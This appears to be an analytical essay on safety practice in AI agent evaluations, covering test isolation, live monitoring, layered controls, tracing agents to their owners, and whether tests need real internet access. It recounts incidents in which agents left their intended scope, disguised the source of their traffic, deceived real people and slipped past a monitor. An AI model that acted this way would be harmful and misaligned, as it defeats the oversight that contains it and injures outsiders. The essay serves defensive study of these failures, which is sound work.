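| Verify isolation independently | Partly: required before each evaluation, but testers may check their own work | Unclear; security plans announced | Partly: internal team being set up | Promised: new network controls, with no outside check listed |
| Use reserved names | Not listed | Unclear | Not listed; promises better name checks | Not listed |
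| Make test traffic traceable to its owner | Not listed | Unclear | Not listed | Not listed |
| Keep a stop mechanism outside the agent's reach | Yes: live monitor ends the run | Unclear | Promised: stronger monitoring and containment | Partly: staff can end runs; live blocking being introduced |
| Give notice to outsiders | Not listed | Unclear | Not listed | Not listed |
| Review harm to outsiders beforehand | Partly: separate assessment for tests that need internet access | Unclear | Promised, for name collisions | Partly: staff must justify internet access |
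| Report accidents | Yes; regular process being set up | Yes, but sometimes late | Partly: no total given | Yes |

The testers have focused on keeping agents inside their tests and stopping those that get out. None of the three testers whose rules are clear has promised to label its traffic or give notice. These measures matter less when a test is fully sealed, but labelled traffic and reserved names would still help if the seal failed.

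Testers have followed the reporting rule more widely than any other, although they did so after an accident and largely decided for themselves how and when to report. OpenAI took about a month to notify the Australian agency whose portal its agent had entered.

Outsiders have checked very little of this. The METR and Redwood Research investigation at OpenAI examined what the agents had done, not whether the new safeguards worked. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents, and when AISI published its report, it was still settling the scope of a METR review. Irregular has named no outside reviewer.

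Anthropic tested its monitors against its own incidents. It reports that the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. When Anthropic made a similar claim earlier, Casar objected that outsiders could not evaluate it without the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, which allows some outside checking. Even if the monitors catch known incidents, they may miss new ones.

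### Why live monitoring is difficult

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Testers tell the agents in these simulations to carry out attacks, so an ordinary security monitor raises alarms constantly.

Suppose a monitor catches every real incident but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. In 10,000 runs with one real incident, it would raise about 101 alarms, only one of them genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor would have to flag no more than one harmless run in 10,000.

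Testers can make monitoring much easier by sealing the test. Any connection to an outside address, apart from the link to the model itself, is then a reason to stop the run. The monitor doesn't need to judge whether the agent's attack is legitimate, which it must do for every connection in an open test. Anthropic's rule that the monitor should know the scope of the exercise helps if the scope is precise.

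The Record questioned whether Irregular's plans were consistent, since the company called manual review insufficient but made more of it one of its main safeguards. The two positions are compatible if people review only a small number of reliable alarms, but would be hard to reconcile if people had to read thousands of long runs. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which would make reading that many runs especially difficult.

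### A simulation of layered controls

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, used a simulation to compare isolation, monitoring and combinations of controls. In their model, an agent harms an outsider only if five things happen: it takes a forbidden shortcut, leaves its containment, gains usable access, keeps that access long enough, and avoids detection. The probability of an incident is the product of the five probabilities:

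P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

They simulated 100,000 runs for each set of controls.

| Controls | Simulated incident rate |
|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 2.498% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.868% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.093% |
| Strong isolation, monitoring, credential controls and authorisation | 0.301% |

Ozer and colleagues chose all the model's parameters themselves and fitted none of them to data from OpenAI, Hugging Face or other deployed systems, so these figures don't estimate how often real tests go wrong. When they randomly changed every coefficient by up to 25% in either direction, layered controls came out best in all 300 trials.

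The model's structure favours layers, which makes that result less impressive. Halving one of the five probabilities halves the incident rate, and halving all five divides it by 32. Small changes to the coefficients don't alter this. Monitoring affects two stages in the model and isolation only one, which helps to explain why monitoring alone did better than isolation alone. "Strong" isolation has an average strength of only 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the simulation doesn't represent a test with no outside connection.

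In real tests, one mistake can also defeat several layers. For example, the biased reasoning that led Mythos 5 to continue also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs. In the Irregular tests, the agents had no containment to escape because they already had open internet access. The simulation makes a clear case for using several safeguards, but it can't show which one a tester should prioritize.

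### Tracing an agent to its owner

During the July attack, Hugging Face could see that someone was in its systems, and OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in its test. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The two companies learned that the incidents were connected only when their investigations overlapped.

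Chocron and colleagues point out that the victim and the company hosting the AI model each have only part of the evidence. The victim sees what the agent does but not whose account it uses, while the host has records of the account but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm.

One proposal uses a marker called a canary to link an agent's activity to its session at the company that hosts the model. Suppose an agent keeps sending messages to a company's support desk. An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team, puts an unusual reference code in the reply. When the agent reads the reply, the code enters the host's records. The investigator gives the host the code and the approximate time, and the host searches for the session that received it.

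A short code is usually enough to avoid a false match. A code of six random letters or digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. Even if a million other sessions each contained such a code, the chance that any of them matched would be about one in 2,200. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection in tests with operators who weren't trying to hide. They also developed a version based on the meaning of the text for operators who are trying to hide.

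The agent has to read the marker, so the method can't trace an agent that has already left. It works only if a company hosts the model and keeps records, and the investigator has to work out which company to ask. For laboratory tests, the company would have to search the records of its own internal runs as well as its customers'.

A tester can make its traffic much easier to trace by labelling it beforehand, as the ZMap researchers did. An AI tester could send all permitted traffic through a gateway with a descriptive name and a contact address. The gateway would have to block every other route, because an agent might otherwise disguise the source of its traffic, as AISI's agent did. A company that noticed the traffic could then contact the tester at once, instead of searching for days, as happened with the source of the Army's fake retirement-plan email.

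### Whether a test needs the real internet

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. Without it, a laboratory might underestimate a dangerous model and release it. AISI gave a similar reason for its open tests. The argument is serious because a released model could harm far more people than a test accident could.

It doesn't excuse Irregular's own incidents, because nobody had meant to give the models internet access in those tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during a test is a matter of "basic control measures". His point applies well to Irregular, but less well to AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access.

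Developers can run fewer open tests by running a sealed one first. If an agent can do something dangerous without the internet, the developer has enough reason to add safeguards and doesn't need an open test. An open test is most useful when the sealed result falls just short of the level that would justify safeguards. A sealed test can overstate an agent's ability if its simulated network lacks the defenders of a real one, and internet access alone wouldn't correct that.

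"The internet" also covers several different things, and few tests need all of them. Testers can provide many of these resources, such as the tools that AISI's agents needed, in other ways:

| What an attacker gets from the internet | Safer substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software and manuals | Copies stored inside the test | The agent may need something nobody thought to copy |
| Websites and email | Simulated services | The agent may recognise a fake, or mistake something real for one |
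| Systems to attack | Systems whose owners have agreed | Volunteers may have better security than most |
| People to deceive | People who have agreed to an unannounced test | Volunteers may be more suspicious than most |

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, switched to testing on copies after a trial run caused trouble. They had asked an agent to fetch a nonexistent file from a researcher's website. The agent then searched the researcher's public code and read every text file there, including a well-known AI safety test that contained requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter escalated to university administrators and campus security.

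For the main study, Jha and colleagues copied ten other researchers' home pages and served the copies from inside the test. They also gave the agents a fake email tool, which let the team count unwanted emails without anyone receiving them. But they left the rest of the internet open, including the site that hosts most public code, so the copies did not protect anything else those ten researchers had put online.

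Their results support Anthropic's rule about checking that a task has a solution. In 2,000 runs with a simulated error, such as a missing file, 1,297 (65%) included at least one action that they rated medium or high severity. This category covers much more than break-ins, including intrusive searching, and AI models did much of the classification. Still, the agents met only ordinary errors, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

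The more often agents meet convincing simulated services in tests, the more reason they have to mistake a real service for a simulated one, as Anthropic's research model did. Simulated services are therefore safest when the test is also properly isolated and the prompt forbids the agent to go further even if it thinks everything is fake.

Simulations also contain only what their designers think of. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that had no solution within scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so its checks before release didn't show how badly Mythos 5 would behave. In AISI's open test, agents deceived real people, which AISI hadn't expected. Anthropic later reproduced similar behaviour in a simulation, but by then it knew what to look for.

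One compromise is to test agents on systems whose owners consent. A company could let an agent attack its live website while the tester's network controls stop it from reaching anything else. The agent would face a real system and its defences, and the company could prepare backups and watch for damage. The hosting provider would also need to agree, and the records of the company's customers would need protection, since the company can't simply consent to an intrusion into their privacy. This is close to an ordinary penetration test, and the NIST template would cover most of it.

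Testers can't get consent for an experiment that shows what an agent does when it can choose among millions of strangers, and a monitor that reacts after a message has been sent is too late to protect the recipient. Anthropic says that when tests of its unreleased models need internet access, it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. This is a sensible condition, but the people making the decision also want the results, sometimes within days, so a reviewer with no stake in the evaluation would be better placed to refuse.
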